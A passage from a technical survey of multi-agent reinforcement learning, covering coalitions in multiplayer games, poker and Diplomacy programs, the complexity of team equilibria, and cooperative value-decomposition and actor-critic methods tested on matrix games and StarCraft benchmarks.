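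A third loss is that a player who cannot win may decide who does, which board-game players call kingmaking. Suppose three players take turns removing any number of counters from any one pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With one pile of 1 and one of 2, the first player cannot win. Removing either whole pile lets the second player take the rest and win, while removing one counter from the larger pile lets the third player win. The first player's choice therefore decides the winner, even if the other two play perfectly. *Three-player impartial games* studies games of this kind and shows that in most positions no player can force a win against the other two combined.

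### Alliances that learners miss

Coalitions may be profitable, but independent learners often fail to form them. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) generated 1,000 random symmetric three-player games with two actions per player. They fixed one player's policy and checked whether the other two faced a social dilemma, in which each is tempted to act in a way that leaves both worse off. In 54% of the games, at least one of the fixed policies they tried created such a dilemma.

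One of their examples is the coin game in different units. Suppose C always shows heads. A and B would each earn 1 if both showed tails. But if B shows tails with probability $b$, A earns an average of $b - 2(1-b) = 3b - 2$ from tails and $b$ from heads, so heads is better unless B is certain to show tails. In simulations, both learners drifted to heads and earned nothing, unless they started at the alliance.

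Hughes and colleagues let agents offer each other binding contracts about their future actions. In a toy model of economic competition, agents with contracts did better than agents without them. Ordinary self-play has no such contracts, so a program trained that way may get little practice against an alliance.

### Pluribus and six-player poker

Despite these problems, self-play has worked very well in poker with more than two players. Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It first computed a rough strategy for the whole game with counterfactual regret minimisation. In each round of training, the program simulated a hand and worked out what the alternatives to one player's decisions would have earned. It then shifted probability towards the actions that would have earned more. To shrink the game, it considered at most 14 bet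 sizes at a time and treated similar hands as identical. Training took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices.

During play, Pluribus refined this strategy by searching a few moves ahead. The search let every remaining player choose among four ways of continuing from there: the rough strategy, or a version of it that folds, calls or raises more often. Predictable play then looked bad because an opponent could switch to a continuation that punished it. A search that assumed opponents would follow one fixed strategy from then on could miss this weakness. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who assumes that the opponent mixes equally sees no harm in always choosing rock.

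In the main experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days, always against five professionals who had each won more than $1 million. It won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (a standard forced bet) per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. The copies won an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15 thousandths. Both results are statistically significant on a one-sided test, though the size of Pluribus's advantage is uncertain.

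The method is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium with six players, and even an equilibrium would not guarantee a good result. Neither experiment tested Pluribus against opponents who had agreed to work together. The professionals played under aliases without knowing who else was at the table, and the copies of Pluribus had no means of colluding. The results therefore show that Pluribus plays very well against skilled players acting separately, but they give little evidence of how much a coalition could win.

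### Why poker is easier than it looks

MacQueen and Wright (2023) offer an explanation for this success in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*. When every player minimises regret, their joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a distribution over joint actions from which no player gains by committing in advance to a policy of its own. The players' actions may be correlated because they learned together. A player that uses its own part of the distribution in a game with new players loses that correlation.

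If the game is a sum of two-player constant-sum games, one for each pair, however, each player's part of the distribution belongs to a Nash equilibrium. But the other players can still gang up on one player. In one of MacQueen and Wright's examples, players 1 and 2 can attack each other or player 0, who can relax or defend. If 1 and 2 attack each other and 0 relaxes, nobody gains by changing alone, since a player who attacked 0 instead would be open to attack from the other. If both attack 0, they take 0's points safely.

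A player is safe if its policy is also close to an equilibrium in each two-player game taken separately. Suppose the real game's payoffs differ by at most $\delta$ from such a sum of two-player games, and nobody can gain more than $\gamma$ by deviating in any one of them. Then new opponents can cost a player in an $n$-player game at most

$$(n-1)\gamma + 2\delta$$

compared with what it earned in training. MacQueen and Wright tested this on three-player Leduc poker, a game with eight cards. They ran self-play many times and fitted a sum of two-player games to the resulting policies. On average $\delta$ was 0.009 and $\gamma$ was 0.004, so the bound is about 0.026 per hand. The actual losses against policies from other runs were smaller still. A toy version of the cooperative game Hanabi gave much higher values.

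These numbers cover only the policies that self-play found, so they do not bound the damage from a deliberate coalition. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that skilled play in Texas hold'em has the same structure, but the game is too large to check this directly.

### Diplomacy: competitors who need allies

The board game Diplomacy is a harder test because players can make little progress alone. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Each starts with three or four, and whoever controls 18 wins. On every turn, all players write down their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can hold its position, move, carry an army across water or support another unit, including one that belongs to another player. If the game ends in a draw, researchers commonly score player $i$, who has $C_i$ centres, as

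$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

The scores always sum to 1, so the players' interests are opposed overall, and equally good players average 1/7, or 14.3%.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained a program, DORA, by self-play with no human data to play the "no-press" version of Diplomacy, in which players cannot exchange messages. A player often has more than $10^{20}$ possible sets of orders, so a network proposes a few candidates and DORA computes an approximate equilibrium among them. In a two-player variant, France against Austria, DORA averaged 78% against top human players after a correction for luck, so the huge number of possible orders did not in itself prevent strong play.

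The researchers put one copy of a program in a seven-player game with six copies of another, and the results depended on who else was playing. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games.

| One copy of | Six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| **DORA** | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| **SearchBot** | DORA | 1.1% |
| **DORA** | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| **DORA from a second training run** | DORA | 3.2% |

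The lone program did worse than average every time, even when the only difference was the random seed used in training. If one program were weaker, the stronger one should have done well when it was alone. The pattern suggests that each run settled on its own conventions, ways of coordinating that work only if everyone uses them. A support order is useless unless it matches the other unit's move exactly, so two allies must agree on which unit attacks and which supports, and self-play does not favor the choice that people make.

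### Keeping self-play close to human play

Starting from a network that imitates people is not enough, because further self-play leads it away from human habits. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, added a penalty that stays in place throughout training. Player $i$ maximises

$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i, \tau_i)$$

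where $\tau_i$ is a policy trained to imitate human games. This is the same kind of penalty that magnetic mirror descent uses, with human play as the magnet. If the other players' policies are fixed and action $a$ is worth $Q(a)$, the best policy is proportional to $\tau_i(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$.

Suppose people choose one move 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the rarer move is worth 0.05 more. The program chooses the rarer move about 15% of the time with $\lambda = 0.1$ and about 94% of the time with $\lambda = 0.01$. The penalty therefore lets the program correct clear mistakes but keeps human habits where the choice makes little difference, such as between equally good conventions.

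The resulting program, Diplodocus, models other players with a range of $\lambda$ values, from those who stay close to typical human play to those who mostly seek reward. This lets it predict human behaviour, and it uses a low $\lambda$ for its own moves so that it does not copy human errors.

The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had one program and six people, who did not know which player was the program. The organisers paid the participants by the hour rather than for results to discourage collusion. The table gives each program's rank by Elo rating among the 43 players who played at least five games.

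| Program | Average score (± standard error) | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| **Diplodocus-High** | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| **Diplodocus-Low** | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| **Best response to imitated human play** | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| **DORA** | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

Each program played only 50 games, and the researchers acknowledge that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus beats the best people. But three expert players who judged the games without knowing which program was which all picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest. Each also named a version of Diplodocus as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

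### Cicero and negotiation

In full Diplomacy, players negotiate in private before each turn, and nothing binds them to their promises. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, built Cicero for this version. It combines planning with a language model trained on messages from about 40,000 human games. During each negotiation period, Cicero repeats these steps:

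1. It predicts the other players' moves from the board and its conversations with them, using a policy that imitates people and a penalty like the one in Diplodocus.
2. It chooses its own best orders given those predictions.
3. It picks orders for the player it is talking to that would help Cicero and that this player might plausibly accept.
4. The language model writes a message that fits both sets of orders, and filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or give too much away.

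If another player promises to withdraw, Cicero predicts that player's move using both the promise and how much the player would gain by breaking it, with no separate test for lies.

Cicero played 40 games of Diplomacy in an anonymous online league in 2022. It averaged 25.8% of the total score, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. Cicero's six opponents in each game split the rest of the score, so their average falls as Cicero's rises. A better benchmark is 14.3%, an equal share among seven players. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five.

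The league allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn, which limited how detailed the bargaining could be. Cicero also planned its messages for the current turn, without accounting for how they might affect its relationship with a player later. Its success therefore shows that a program can coordinate joint moves with people, but is weaker evidence that one can build trust over a whole game.

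Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that self-play without human data was enough for multiplayer poker because poker gives players few opportunities to cooperate. This fits MacQueen and Wright's analysis. Both games are zero-sum, so that condition cannot explain why the same approach worked in one and failed in the other.

### Two teams and a shared coin

In Diplomacy, players form and break alliances during play, whereas the rules of a two-team zero-sum game fix the teams. Everyone on one team receives the same reward $u$, and everyone on the other receives $-u$. Hide-and-seek and *dou dizhu* both have this form.

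If teammates can share everything they know, each team can act as a single player and the minimax theorem applies. For this reason, Brown and Sandholm treat the five-against-five video game Dota 2 as a two-player game. In bridge, by contrast, partners cannot see each other's cards or discuss them freely.

The coin game shows what a team loses if its members can't coordinate. Suppose A and B pool their winnings and play as a team against C. If C must reveal its probabilities first, A and B can both show the side that C shows less often and earn at least 1 between them. If A and B must reveal theirs first and toss separate coins, C always has a reply that earns it at least 0, so the team can guarantee no more than 0. In a two-player zero-sum game, the order would make no difference.

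A and B can close the gap by sharing a coin and both showing the side it lands on, which earns them 1 on average whatever C does. No pair of separate coins can produce two heads half the time and two tails the other half. The team can toss its coin before the game, so it needs no communication during play. In a card game, the coin would select a joint plan specifying what each partner does with every possible hand.

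In a team-maxmin equilibrium, a solution concept that von Stengel and Koller introduced in 1997, teammates randomise separately and choose the policies with the best guarantee, which is 0 in the coin game. Another solution concept lets them correlate their policies beforehand, which raises the guarantee to 1. According to *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026), computing a team-maxmin equilibrium is NP-hard, and this has led researchers to focus on correlated plans, particularly for games with several moves.

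### How hard team equilibria are to compute

Finding even one Nash equilibrium is hard when teammates randomise separately. Researchers describe the difficulty using two classes of problem, PPAD and CLS. PPAD contains problems that a fixed-point argument guarantees have a solution, and finding an equilibrium of a general two-player game is among the hardest of them. CLS is the part of PPAD in which a local search that improves step by step is also certain to reach a solution. The hardest problems in each class are called complete, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for them.

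| Team sizes | Difficulty of finding a Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|
| **One against one** | Polynomial time, by linear programming |
| **Two or more against one** | CLS-complete |
| **Two or more against two or more** | PPAD-complete |

*Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) proved the result in the middle row for large teams, and *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) extended it to teams of two. Anagnostides and colleagues proved the result in the last row in June 2026. Games between two teams of two are therefore as hard to solve as games with no restriction on rewards, even though they have only two opposed interests.

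The rows also differ in how accurate a solution must be for the problem to be hard. With a single adversary, the hardness result applies when the permitted error is exponentially small, but with two players on each side it applies even when the error shrinks polynomially with the size of the game. Anagnostides and colleagues say this helps explain an earlier finding that several natural learning algorithms fail to converge in two-against-two games.

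These are worst-case results, so they do not rule out strong play in particular games. Sokota and colleagues' program played *dou dizhu* well while controlling the two teammates separately. It is still unknown whether allowing a fixed error, such as 1% of the largest reward, would make equilibria easy to find when the number of players is fixed. In 2016, Aviad Rubinstein gave strong evidence that finding such approximate equilibria in general games takes more than polynomial time, but nobody has extended his result to games between two teams.

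## Pure cooperation: learning from a shared reward

When agents have identical rewards, any joint policy that maximises their common return is a Nash equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that if all the agents also see the full state, planning is a single-agent problem, because a planner can treat each joint action as one action. Planning becomes harder when the agents see different things and have to act separately. Learning adds another difficulty, because the shared reward does not show how much each agent contributed to it.

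### When each agent sees only part of the state

The standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP:

$$\langle\, I,\; S,\; A_1,\dots,A_n,\; T,\; R,\; \Omega_1,\dots,\Omega_n,\; O,\; \gamma \,\rangle$$

This is a partially observable stochastic game in which all agents share one reward function $R$. $\Omega_i$ is the set of agent $i$'s possible observations, and $O$ gives the probability of each combination of observations. Each agent chooses its actions using only its own history $h_i$ of observations and actions.

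In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, first presented in 2000, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) studied how hard it is to decide whether a team can earn a given expected reward within a fixed number of steps. They showed that the problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents. This places it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and no polynomial-time algorithm can solve these. For a single agent that sees the full state, as in a Markov decision process, the problem is P-complete and can be solved in polynomial time. It is PSPACE-complete if the agent sees only part of the state.

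The difference arises because a team's actions for all histories have to be chosen together, not because each agent has more policies. With two possible observations, two actions and five decisions, an agent can face 31 different histories, so it has $2^{31}$ (about 2.1 billion) policies whether or not it has a partner. But a lone agent can choose its best action using only its current probability for each state, regardless of what it would have done after a different history. A team member's best action depends on what its partner will do, which depends on what the partner has seen.

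Bernstein and colleagues' proof shows this with a tiling puzzle. The puzzle is to decide whether given types of tile can fill a large square grid so that all neighbouring tiles match. In the game, the environment picks two cells at random and shows each agent only one of them. Each agent then names a tile for its cell. The team loses a point if the cells are neighbours and the tiles do not match, or if both agents have the same cell and name different tiles. Since neither agent knows the other's cell, a team that never loses a point must have a solution to the whole puzzle. A controller that saw both cells would only need two tiles that fit. The environment needs 40 coin flips to pick two cells from a grid of 1,024 by 1,024, so a short game can contain a puzzle with more than a million cells.

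According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), the problem is easier, though still NP-complete, if the agents' observations together reveal the state and no agent's actions affect what happens to another agent or what that agent observes. In the general case, even finding a locally optimal joint policy is NP-hard, as *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007) notes. Learning methods for large problems therefore aim for good joint policies without a guarantee that they are the best.

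### The climbing game

Cooperating agents face obstacles other than hidden information. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduces a game with one state and two agents, each with three actions, in which simple learners still miss the best outcome. The actions are called high, middle and safe, and the table shows the reward that both agents receive for each pair of actions.

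| | B: high | B: middle | B: safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: high** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **A: middle** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **A: safe** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The agents get the highest reward, 11, when both choose high. At the start of training, they try their actions more or less at random. Against a random partner, A earns an average of −6.3 from high, −7.7 from middle and 3.7 from safe. B's averages are −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. Independent Q-learners estimate these averages, so both start to prefer safe, and they earn 5 when both choose it.

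They do not stay there. Once A mostly plays safe, B finds that middle earns 6 and starts to play it most of the time. A then finds that middle earns 7 and switches too. Neither can now gain by changing alone, so the learners stop changing their actions. To reach 11 they would have to switch to high together, since a lone switch lowers the team's reward by 37. Even if B never played safe, A would prefer high only if B chose high more than about 77% of the time.

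Claus and Boutilier proved that such learners almost surely reach an equilibrium if they keep trying every action, explore less and less, and reduce their learning rates suitably. They did not prove which equilibrium the learners reach. Joint action learners did little better. They had learned that a reward of 11 was available, but they still valued each of their own actions by its average reward, given their partner's past behaviour.

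*Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this problem relative overgeneralisation and gives a version for $n$ agents. The reward is $n$ if all of them choose the first of three actions, 0 if only some do, and $n/2$ if none does. The first action is the best, but it looks worse as the team grows. With six agents acting at random, it earns an agent about 0.02 on average, while each of the others earns 0.40.

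One remedy is for each agent to judge an action optimistically, by the best reward it has ever produced, on the assumption that its partner will learn to cooperate. In the climbing game, A's estimates then become 11, 7 and 6, B's become 11, 7 and 5, and both choose high. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) reviews several such learning rules. Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller's 2000 rule ignores every update that would lower an estimate. It provably finds the optimum if the environment is deterministic and only one joint action is best.

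Both conditions matter. If an action gives a reward of 20 one time in ten and −10 otherwise, its average reward is −7, but a learner that ignores bad results will value it at 20. Learners with gentler rules lower their estimates slowly, or ignore bad results only early in training. Claus and Boutilier showed the problem with several optima in another game, where two joint actions each give a reward of 10 and mixing them gives −10. Purely optimistic agents kept failing to coordinate, but agents reached an optimum every time when they weighted each hoped-for reward by how likely their partner seemed to be to choose the matching action.

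### Credit assignment

In larger problems an agent also has to work out how much its own action contributed to the shared reward. Suppose ten robots each independently collect an item half the time, and the team's reward is the number of items collected. The variance of the team's reward is ten times that of one robot's own count, so a robot that sees only the team's reward needs roughly ten times as many samples to detect the effect of a change in its behaviour.

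The problem can also stop an agent from learning at all. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes "lazy" agents with the example of a two-player football team. One player learns to score before the other does. The team then scores less often when the weaker player shoots than when it leaves the ball to its partner, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and never gets the practice it needs. The researchers saw the same thing in simple mazes, even when a central learner controlled both agents.

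An older approach gives each agent a difference reward, which is the team's reward minus what the team would have received if that agent had taken some default action. This removes most of the noise that the other agents' behaviour adds to the reward. But someone has to choose the default action, and computing what the team would have received requires a simulator or a model of the reward.

### Summing the agents' values

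Most current methods use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm can use the full state and everything the agents observe and do. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own history. This gives the algorithm more information to learn from without requiring the agents to communicate when they act.

Sunehag and colleagues' value-decomposition networks (VDN) estimate the value of a joint action as a sum with one term for each agent:

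$$Q_{tot}(h,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(h_i,a_i)$$

The algorithm updates the sum with the ordinary Q-learning rule, using only the team's reward, and passes the error back to all the agents' networks. This divides credit among the agents because each network's input is only its own agent's history. If the team scores whenever agent 2 delivers an item, agent 2's network can predict the reward and agent 1's usually cannot, so $Q_2$ comes to account for the reward.

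Sunehag and colleagues observed this in a task called Fetch, where two agents carry items through a maze. The team earned 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each delivery. Just before a delivery, the value learned for the agent with the item rose sharply while its partner's did not. VDN did much better than independent or centralised learning across seven two-agent tasks, with ten training runs each. In the hardest version of Fetch, which has one narrow corridor, one agent still became lazy unless the two shared a network. Sharing a network caused difficulties in another task, where one agent's actions were worth ten times as much as the other's.

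A sum cannot represent actions that are worth more together than separately. Rashid and colleagues give an example with two agents and two actions, here called X and Y.

| Joint action | Reward | VDN's best fit |
|---|---|---|
| **Both X** | 0 | −1.5 |
| **One X, one Y** | 1 | 2.5 |
| **Both Y** | 8 | 6.5 |

VDN still ranks the joint actions correctly, but the error matters when the agents have to choose between this game and another. Rashid and colleagues added an earlier step in which agent 1 chooses either this game or one that always gives a reward of 7. VDN estimated the value of this game at about 6.5, so the agents took the reward of 7 instead of the available 8.

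### Monotonic mixing

QMIX, the method Rashid and colleagues propose, replaces the sum with a more flexible function. They start from what separate execution requires. If every agent picks the action with the highest value in its own network, the result should be the joint action with the highest total value:

$$\arg\max_a Q_{tot}(h,a) = \big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1,a_1),\,\dots,\,\arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n,a_n)\big)$$

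This is the individual-global-max condition. It also reduces the computation needed for training, because the Q-learning target needs the best joint action at every step. With five agents and six actions each, the algorithm compares 30 individual values instead of 7,776 joint ones.

A sum satisfies the condition, and so does any function that never falls when one agent's value rises:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

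QMIX combines the agents' values in a small mixing network whose weights cannot be negative, which guarantees this property. A second network sets those weights from the full state, so the combination can change with the situation. After training, the agents no longer need either network. In the example above, QMIX can give X a value of 0 and Y a value of 1 for each agent, then map totals of 0, 1 and 2 to rewards of 0, 1 and 8. It therefore made the right choice in the two-step game.

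Monotonic mixing also has a limit. If a single entry of the table changes from 0 to 2, QMIX cannot represent the resulting game.

| | Agent 2: X | Agent 2: Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: X** | 2 | 1 |
| **Agent 1: Y** | 1 | 8 |

Agent 1 should now choose the same action as agent 2. But $Q_1$ has to rank X and Y in one order, and non-negative weights preserve that order whatever agent 2 does. The closest monotonic table gives 8 to the joint action Y, Y and 4/3 to each of the other three. QMIX gets those three values wrong here but still finds the best joint action.

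It does worse in the climbing game. If both agents try all their actions equally often, VDN's best fit ranks actions by the same averages that mislead independent learners. The closest monotonic table also ranks safe highest for both agents. Either method would at first choose the joint action worth 5, even though the training data include the one worth 11. Weighted QMIX, a later variant, gives errors less weight when the estimate is too high than when it is too low, which restores some of the optimism of the earlier rules.

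### A counterfactual baseline

Other methods adjust the policies directly. In actor-critic learning, the actor is the policy and the critic is a value estimate used only during training. The algorithm makes an action more likely if it did better than a baseline (a positive advantage) and less likely if it did worse (a negative advantage).

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, designed a baseline for credit assignment. Their method, COMA, trains a central critic $Q(s,a)$ on the full state and the joint action. Agent $i$'s advantage is

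$$A_i(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q\big(s,(a_i',a_{-i})\big)$$

The sum is the value the team could expect if agent $i$ chose again from its own policy while the others kept their actions. Suppose one robot picks up an item worth 1, an action its policy chooses half the time, while a second robot wanders about. The first robot's baseline is 0.5, so its advantage is 0.5. The item would have been collected whatever the second robot did, so the second robot's baseline is 1 and its advantage is 0. The update therefore changes only the first robot's policy, even though both robots received the same reward.

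The method resembles a difference reward, but the critic replaces the extra simulations and the agent's own policy replaces the default action. Some of the noise remains. *Local Advantage Actor-Critic for Robust Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the baseline holds the teammates' actions fixed at the ones they took. If those teammates are exploring, an agent's advantage for the same action can still vary widely between samples.

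A central critic does not solve the climbing game either. When both agents act at random, A's advantages, averaged over B's actions, are −2.9 for high, −4.2 for middle and 7.1 for safe. COMA therefore pushes A towards safe, just as independent learning does. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) proved more generally, in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, that when critics use the agents' histories, central and separate critics produce the same policy update on average, and the central critic's updates vary more.

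Lyu and colleagues also found that a critic given only the true state can mislead agents that cannot observe it. Suppose there is treasure behind one of two doors and an agent can look before it chooses. Looking makes success more likely, but the treasure stays where it is, so a critic that uses the state alone assigns the same value before and after the look. That value does not reflect the information the agent has gained. They recommend giving the critic both the state and the histories.

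### PPO with a shared critic

PPO, the single-agent method mentioned earlier, limits how much each update changes the policy. Let $\rho$ be the new probability of the chosen action divided by its old probability, and $\hat A$ the estimated advantage. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big)$$

where clip keeps $\rho$ between the two limits. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a good action that had a probability of 0.5 gains nothing further once its probability reaches 0.6.

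Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, tested two versions of PPO for teams. In MAPPO, the critic estimates a value $V(s)$ from global information. In IPPO, it uses only what the agent itself observes. Unlike COMA's critic, neither considers alternative actions for individual agents. If all agents use the same value estimate, they all receive the same advantage, whoever earned the reward. MAPPO therefore has no explicit mechanism for credit assignment, so its results help show how well a team can learn without one.

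It can also get stuck in the climbing game. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023), ordinary MAPPO settled on a local optimum, while a version with optimistic updates found the best joint action. The optimistic version earned 275 over 25 rounds, or 11 per round. The other methods compared earned 150 or 175.

### The StarCraft benchmark

Most evidence about these methods comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), which Rashid and colleagues built from StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit, such as a soldier, in a battle against the game's built-in program, and sees only what lies within a fixed distance of that unit. The team's reward depends on the damage it does, the units it destroys and whether it wins. The largest scenario has 27 agents.

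In Rashid and colleagues' own tests, QMIX had the highest average win rate over 14 scenarios, and COMA did much worse than even independent Q-learning. For a few years, results like these made value decomposition look like the better approach. Yu and colleagues then gave PPO the same number of training steps as QMIX, tuned the methods with searches of equal size, and repeated each run with six random seeds. The table shows median win rates in four of their 23 scenarios.

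| Scenario | MAPPO | IPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10 Marines against 11** | 96.9% | 93.0% | 95.3% |
| **6 Zealots against 24 Zerglings** | 100% | 98.4% | 84.4% |
| **27 Marines against 30** | 93.8% | 69.5% | 39.1% |
| **6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots** | 88.3% | 84.4% | 9.4% |

In most scenarios both PPO methods did at least as well as QMIX. In six simulated football exercises, MAPPO succeeded in 66–95% of attempts and QMIX in 3–16%. The two PPO methods also scored about as well as specialised methods in two-player Hanabi, though IPPO fell behind with five players.

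Credit assignment and central information may still matter. IPPO won nearly every game in many scenarios without a special baseline or a central critic, but those scenarios may not require them. Lyu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after comparing critics on a wide range of popular benchmarks. They found no significant difference on most tasks, and noted that agents in these tasks can often observe nearly everything that matters.

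Benjamin Ellis and colleagues identified a more basic flaw in 2022. Each SMAC scenario always starts with the same units in the same places. The researchers trained policies that received no observations of the battle, only the time step and the agent's identity, and these still won a substantial share of games in many scenarios. A team can thus do well by memorising a sequence of actions.

Their replacement, SMACv2, randomizes the unit types and starting positions in each battle. It also gives each unit type its true sight and attack ranges, whereas SMAC used the same ranges for all types. Agents therefore have to respond to what they observe and adapt to different teammates. High scores on the original SMAC are still evidence that a method can train many agents at once, but they are weak evidence that those agents coordinate using what each of them sees.

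### Recent comparisons

*Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jo, Lee and Han, 2026) returns to the weakness that the climbing game exposed. It uses a game with three good joint actions, worth 8, 7 and 6, and swaps the 8 and the 6 after training. QMIX doesn't find the best joint action before or after the swap, and Weighted QMIX fails to follow the change.

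Rewards rarely change like this in practice, but a learner's estimates do, as it explores and finds that some joint action is better than it seemed. Jo and colleagues' method, S2Q, keeps several value functions. The first learns the best joint action. The second learns with that action's value pushed down, so it finds the next best, and so on. During training, the agents communicate so that they all follow the same value function. In the test game, S2Q had already stored the third joint action when that action became the best, and S2Q switched to it quickly.

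Jo and colleagues report that S2Q consistently outperformed other methods on StarCraft and simulated football. However, they designed S2Q themselves and chose the rival methods and settings. Yu and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because careful tuning of an ordinary method overturned an apparently settled ranking. The matrix games are more limited but easier to interpret, since anyone can check which joint action is best. *QSIM* (2026), which proposes another form of Q-learning for teams, also uses the climbing game to test whether learners escape a local optimum.

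### Teams of language models

Researchers now also use reinforcement learning to train teams of language-model agents. Typically, one model, the orchestrator, splits a task into parts, starts sub-agents to work on them, and combines their results. If the only reward is for a correct final answer, the agents are playing a cooperative game with a shared reward, but the number of agents can change from task to task.

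*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Chenchen Zhang, 2026), a survey of work up to May 2026, calls Moonshot's Kimi the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. Moonshot reported that Kimi K2.5 could direct up to 100 sub-agents over 1,500 coordinated steps, and that K2.6 could direct up to 300 over 4,000 steps. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer coding tools that run agents in parallel, but their public documents do not reveal whether the companies train the agents to coordinate.

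Credit assignment is harder here than in StarCraft because a single reward may follow thousands of decisions. A common way to train one model is to run a task several times and compare each result with the average. Suppose a team succeeds in two runs out of eight, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average is 0.25, so every decision in a successful run receives an advantage of 0.75, including those of a sub-agent whose false result the orchestrator ignored. In the failed runs, a sub-agent that did its part perfectly receives −0.25.

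The same problem applies to the orchestrator's own choices. If it starts five sub-agents and the answer is right, the reward does not show whether two would have been enough. A counterfactual baseline could in principle be used to find out, but estimating it requires either a critic that can predict the outcome of a long exchange of text or many more model runs.

The survey lists eight levels for assigning credit, from a single token to the whole team. Most of the training methods it covers assign credit to agents or roles. Only two of its 84 entries assign credit to individual messages, and only one of those estimates what would have happened without a message. Zhang found no method that explicitly trains the decision to stop. The survey covers a selection of the literature, so these counts show which areas have had little research but give only a rough idea of the amount.

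### What remains open

Exploration gets harder very quickly as teams grow. Suppose each agent has three actions and picks one at random with probability 0.1. It then tries a particular action that it does not prefer once in 30 steps. Two agents try a particular pair of such actions together once in 900 steps, and five agents try a particular combination once in 24.3 million. If the best joint action requires all five to change at once, independent exploration will almost never find it. S2Q helps by making agents explore together, but only around joint actions it has already identified as promising.

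Centralized training also gets harder as teams grow. Each added agent gives a critic that takes every agent's observations more to learn, and makes the shared reward noisier. MAPPO's results with 27 Marines show that a few dozen similar agents are manageable when they can share one network. Agents can share less when they have different roles or when team size varies between tasks.

Most methods also assume a fixed team. QMIX's mixing network, for example, has one input for each agent. *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems* (Saleh Abadi and Soh, 2025) describes what goes wrong when agents leave or join during training. An agent that leaves partway through a task may never receive the reward it helped earn, and one that arrives late may receive credit for work it did not do.

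Saleh Abadi and Soh tested MAPPO and a single-agent form of Q-learning on a 3-by-3 grid where three firefighters put out fires. Firefighters dropped out to recharge or repair equipment, new fires started, and the equipment's power changed. Performance fell significantly and training became unstable, which they attribute to misassigned credit. But a team with fewer working members and more fires will do worse even if it assigns credit perfectly. Separating the effect of misassigned credit from that of the harder task would require comparing each learner with the best possible policy under the same changes. The absent firefighters also kept their places in the network's input, so the experiment did not test a team that changed size.

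## Cooperating with unfamiliar partners

Most cooperative learning methods train a team together and then test that same team, so its members can rely on conventions that nobody else shares. Copies of the Diplomacy program DORA seem to have done this. A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate. For example, two people who meet in a narrow corridor can both keep left or both keep right, but they collide if one keeps left and the other right.

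How much this matters depends on whom the agent will meet:

- When a fixed team trains together, any convention will do, because every member learns it.
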